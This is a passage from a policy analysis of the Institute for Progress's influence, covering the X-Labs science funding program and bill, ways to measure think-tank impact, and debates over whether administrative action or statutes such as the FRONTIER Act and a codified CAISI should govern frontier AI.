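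Caleb Watney's X-Labs proposal has gone furthest. Most federal science grants go to individual university researchers for short projects specified in advance. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides about $600,000 a year for three to five years. Watney argued in *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that such grants cannot pay for the computing, data and full-time engineers that large AI projects in science need.

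He proposed funding 25 independent research organizations instead. Some would do open-ended basic science, some would build a missing tool or dataset, and some would pass money on to promising researchers. New teams could apply for a smaller planning grant. At most 70% of the organizations could win a second term, which would leave room for newcomers. Agencies could start at once under "other transaction" authority, which lets them sign agreements outside the usual rules for grants and contracts.

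IFP says the proposal inspired a National Science Foundation (NSF) program and a bill from Josh Harder, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. NSF (2025) announced the program in December 2025 as Tech Labs, then renamed it X-Labs. In May 2026, NSF committed up to $1.5 billion over ten years. Harder's office described the bill in *Harder Unveils Landmark Legislation to Supercharge Medical Breakthroughs at Top Science Agency* (2026).

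| | Watney's proposal | NSF program | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | NSF, NIH and the Energy Department | NSF | NIH |
| Planning grant | $1–3 million over two years | Up to $1.5 million over nine months | $1–5 million over up to three years |
| Main award | $10–50 million a year for seven years | $10–50 million a year, in two phases of two to three years | $10–50 million a year for seven years |
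| Control over research | Varies by award; basic science labs choose freely | NSF picks topics and pays by milestone | Four award types much like Watney's |
| New law needed | No | No | Yes |

The bill follows Watney closely. NSF adopted his legal mechanism, his preference for independent teams and his range of annual awards, but not his central idea of giving excellent scientists long-term freedom. NSF's program most resembles his award for building tools. It is also much smaller than he proposed. Its average of $150 million a year would support 3 to 15 labs at a time.

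NSF credited "emerging and established think tanks" and other experts without naming IFP. But Erwin Gianchandani, who leads the NSF directorate that runs X-Labs, had endorsed The Launch Sequence four months before he announced the program, which is evidence of a connection. The idea is older than Watney's proposal, though. Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, told Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, that he had followed the discussion since the early days of focused research organizations (nonprofit teams that tackle one scientific bottleneck). The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* compared the NSF program to these organizations. It is fair to say that IFP "inspired" the program if that means IFP was one of several influences.

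It is too early to know whether the labs work, because in late November 2026 NSF still had calls open and its program page named no winners. The planning phase was due to start in December. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in the summer that NSF had not written the criteria for choosing which teams advance to the main awards. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Launching X-Labs for Breakthrough Science Act of 2025* (2025), lists no action on the bill since its introduction on December 10, 2025. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

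Two other proposals had made less progress by January 2026, when IFP reported on them. The Great Refactor would use AI to remove memory safety errors, a common class of security flaws, from open-source software. Its author, Herbie Bradley, had won grants to explore founding a nonprofit, but IFP was one of the funders, so the grants are weak evidence of outside demand. The Replication Engine would use AI to check whether published scientific results hold up. Its authors were building a version at the Institute for Replication, and a bill based on it was still being drafted.

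### How to measure impact

A think tank can count a success when an official adopts its idea, when someone funds it, when a team delivers it, or when it has the effect its author promised. Most of IFP's cases are at the early stages.

| Case | Adoption | Funding | Delivery | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional chip controls | Action Plan recommended studying location checks | Little needed | No certification scheme | None |
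| H20 ban | Adopted, then reversed | Little needed | About three months | Unmeasured |
| AI Exports Program advice | Submitted in December 2025 | Depends on federal lenders | Program behind schedule in early 2026 | Unknown |
| X-Labs at NSF | Adopted in part | Up to $1.5 billion announced | Planning phase due December 2026 | Too early |
| X-Labs bill | Introduced | None | None | None |
| The Great Refactor | Private donors interested | Exploratory grants | Early planning | None yet |
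| The Replication Engine | Bill in drafting | None reported for the bill | Authors building a version | None yet |

Counterfactual impact is harder to establish than any of these, as Stapp admits. Officials rarely record who persuaded them, and a think tank has good reason to publicize its successes. The best available clue is whether the final policy contains details that only the think tank had proposed. The House bill is fairly good evidence of influence because its four award types match Watney's. The evidence is weak for the H20 ban, since several groups wanted the same thing and officials may already have been preparing it.

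IFP can still deserve some credit for an idea that would have succeeded anyway, if the institute made it happen sooner or improved the design. NSF might have funded focused research organizations eventually, in which case IFP's contribution could be that they were funded a year or two earlier and with a larger budget. Watney also meant to pay for the labs from existing science budgets, so an evaluation would have to compare even a string of discoveries with what the same money would have produced through ordinary grants.

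## Whether administrative fixes are enough for AI

Hardly anyone has accused IFP by name of thinking too small about AI. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, does criticize IFP by name, but over funding. She wrote about the foundations behind the hosts of a 2024 conference on "abundance", a movement that wants government to make it easier to build things. The hosts included IFP and the Breakthrough Institute, whose reply, *Progressives Against Abundance?*, summarizes her argument as a claim that abundance is the latest version of neoliberalism. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* criticizes the movement as a whole and cites polls in which Democratic voters care more about corporate greed than red tape.

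More serious objections concern the general approach of working through agencies, and most of the people who make them are not writing about IFP.

### Duties that need a statute

An agency can't require every AI developer to undergo outside audits unless a law gives it that power. An article in Just Security made this point about President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models, the most capable AI models. Trump could not lawfully have made the reviews mandatory without authority from an existing or new statute.

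The main attempt at a new federal AI law came from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-sponsored the X-Labs bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, 2026, they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call (2026) put at 269 pages. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept outside audits. In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Overriding state laws with a federal one is called preemption.

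Preemption drew most of the opposition. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter from unions, consumer advocates and other groups, and more than 200 state legislators signed a separate letter. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but judged the whole package worse than nothing. He expected courts to read the ban on state laws broadly, so that it would block stronger state laws through 2029 and override existing ones, such as a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

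Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
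| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Hire a federally licensed assessor to judge whether the safety measures are adequate |

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. States could not impose their own requirements for transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, but they could still regulate how people use AI.

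This is much narrower than the EU AI Act, though it still sets general duties by statute. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation said Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and King urged the House to pass it. His organization has published work with IFP, but IFP appears to have taken no public position on either version.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord instead. Like the X-Labs bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse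 in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

That record is the best argument against passing a statute first. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that safety advocates had spent two years pushing for binding rules on dangers that mostly did not exist yet. Such rules impose costs immediately but bring benefits later, and warnings that don't come true make later ones less believable. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that failed in 2024, left behind an organized opposition. Government AI safety institutes had met much less resistance, so Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on building, funding and protecting them, so that expertise and credibility would be in place when the next opportunity for regulation came. He conceded that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly, without smaller warnings first.

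Events in 2026 partly support him, because legislators did respond once the danger was concrete. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and Trahan wrote that this motivated her to back a bill. But CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was supposed to be ready for that moment, and Congress had given it at most $10 million for the year. Bullock agrees with Leicht that government needs expertise, which takes a long time to build, and concludes that Congress should start now by giving an agency real duties and the money to carry them out.

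The claim that broad AI bills always stall also fits Congress better than the states. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and Bullock found that Obernolte and Trahan took parts of their draft almost word for word from California's law.

### What the next president can undo

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework for chip exports, lasted four months. The Commerce Department dropped it two days before companies had to start complying. Biden's security conditions for data centers on federal land also ended under Trump.

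Stapp played down this problem in 2022. He told Hanania, in a conversation about immigration, that with a Democrat in the White House it "doesn't matter that much" if executive action provokes the right, because the executive branch can do so much. But provoking the right matters a good deal once it wins the presidency.

A statute is harder to repeal, but officials who dislike it can still enforce it badly. Bullock saw this risk in the draft because it relied on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been skeptical of AI safety concerns.

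Institutions have lasted better than orders and rules. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute soon after Biden's order, and in 2024 Leicht feared for both. Trump's officials revoked the order but kept the institute and renamed it CAISI. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to write CAISI into statute, so that only Congress could abolish it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need.

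The June draft, a separate bill from the FRONTIER Act, would have codified CAISI and put it in charge of the audits. The FRONTIER Act leaves CAISI out and assigns the audits to a new under secretary of commerce.

The vote is good evidence that administrative work can help lead to a statute. The same committee voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers access to computing power and data, and it began as a pilot under Biden's order. A co-sponsor of the draft, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, described securing more money for CAISI in the 2027 spending bills as "laying the groundwork" for broader legislation.

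All of this evidence concerns bodies that provide a service. Writing such bodies into law is easier than imposing duties on companies. The duties in the FRONTIER Act come more from state legislatures than from any federal agency.

Administrative work can also make a statute harder to pass. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, thinks Biden's order did this. Only one party supported it, so Republicans came to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and he thinks the order was too weak to justify that harm. The unanimous vote on CAISI suggests the damage was not permanent, at least for testing.

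### Workarounds that keep a broken system going

Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America and was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, argued in 2026 that workarounds can preserve a broken system. She conceded that most exemptions are right at the time. Her argument is about government in general, but several of IFP's proposals are workarounds of this kind.

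Environmental review is the clearest case. Slow reviews delay housing, power lines and factories as well as data centers. AI companies have more money and political influence than most others waiting. Once they have an exemption, they have less reason to lobby for a faster process for everyone. X-Labs could have a similar effect on science funding, since scientists outside the program must still follow the usual grant rules.

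Supporters of exemptions reply that refusing one doesn't fix the system either. A data center or a laboratory loses years while Congress argues, and general reform may never come. An exemption can also show that a different process works. IFP hasn't given up on general reform, as its October 2026 explainer on a broad permitting bill shows.

A workaround probably does more harm if it satisfies many powerful people. The O-1 visa guidance helped far too few people to end employers' demand for more H-1B visas. Exempting the richest companies in the country from environmental delays is more likely to weaken the pressure for reform, though it is unknown whether it has. Giving each exemption an end date could be one safeguard, because its beneficiaries would have to return to Congress or the agency and argue for it again.

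### "Secret Congress" and public support

IFP's preference for working quietly draws on "Secret Congress", an idea Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon described in Yglesias's newsletter, *Slow Boring*. They argued that Congress makes the most progress on issues that cable news ignores, because publicity makes each party oppose whatever the other supports. Stapp cited supporting research, which found that a bill's chances of passing fell when President Obama gave a big speech for it.

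Stapp said coverage by Rachel Maddow or Tucker Carlson is "the kiss of death" for a bill that needs votes from both parties. But he thinks an idea that gets no attention also fails, because party leaders drop provisions that lack support. An idea needs enough public and partisan attention for staffers to see it as a respectable priority for their party. Stapp called this the "sweet spot".

Hanania told Stapp that this theory was in tension with democratic ideals, since it works best when voters aren't paying attention. Stapp accepted the point, but replied that demagogues distort public debate and that most people would support IFP's ideas if they had time to consider them. His example was spending $6 billion a year for ten years to prevent another pandemic, compared with the estimated $16 trillion that Covid cost the American economy.

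That reply depends on what people would think after a fair discussion, so it is only as strong as the evidence about their views. On skilled immigration, Stapp could cite polls showing more than 70% support. But most adults oppose new data centers in their area. They may change their minds, but someone would first have to persuade them publicly.

Green-Lowe wants much more public persuasion. In 2025 he estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he argued that the ratio should be reversed. In his view, the central problem is that AI executives get most of the benefit from releasing a model early, while other people bear much of the harm if it proves dangerous. He argues that researchers already understand this incentive well, so changing it takes political effort rather than more research. He also thinks waiting is dangerous because AI is improving so fast.

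Green-Lowe's criticism applies better to academic research groups than to IFP, whose staff spend much of their time trying to get ideas adopted. But IFP's staff mostly address officials and congressional staff. That can be enough to get visa guidance or a testing center, which few people oppose, but it is unlikely to be enough to pass a law that powerful companies want to stop. Green-Lowe faces a different problem, because loud campaigns also provoke strong opposition, as SB 1047 did.

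AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 midterm elections, and both the technology industry and its critics now expect legislation. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, had asked the incoming Democratic majority to set such standards. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, said that members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation but would have to get it past a presidential veto. He hoped this would produce a light-touch compromise.

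Making policy quietly is probably still possible on technical subjects such as CAISI's budget, research computing and science grants. It is becoming harder on data centers, where even a bill on measurement caused a dispute. At the June committee meeting, Democrat Luz Rivas wanted to amend the bill, which covered measuring data centers' energy and water use, to include their effects on nearby communities. She said the Republican majority threatened to withdraw the bill if she offered the amendment, and she did not offer it.

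### Licensing without a law

All four objections treat administrative action as too weak, too temporary or too quiet, but it can be strong. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration's Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) described as the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Bullock explained that, in practice, this meant ending all public access. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1.

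OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary system had become compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, from the opposite political side, agreed that the framework was voluntary "in name only". It noted that officials had reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it.

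By October the framework was still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis of what he called a "de facto" licensing system, Conner (2026) found it unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether companies could share their models with foreign governments.

The June 12 order was an administrative action under existing law, and it came from the same department that stopped and later restarted H20 chip sales. But it was not incremental, because it restricted a leading company's best product overnight, without a vote in Congress. Bullock criticized it for giving Anthropic no due process and doubted that the export laws, which Congress wrote for other purposes, clearly allowed it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "arbitrary" and "post-hoc" but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe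 models.

The FRONTIER Act would allow similar intervention under stricter rules. The commerce secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the company could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as foreign access, and the courts would have to decide whether the law allowed that.

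A statute would therefore limit the government as well as the companies, which gives even opponents of heavy regulation a reason to want one. The June 12 order would easily pass IFP's usual tests of importance, tractability and neglectedness, so IFP would also need to ask whether an official should be able to use such power without published criteria, a time limit or a hearing.
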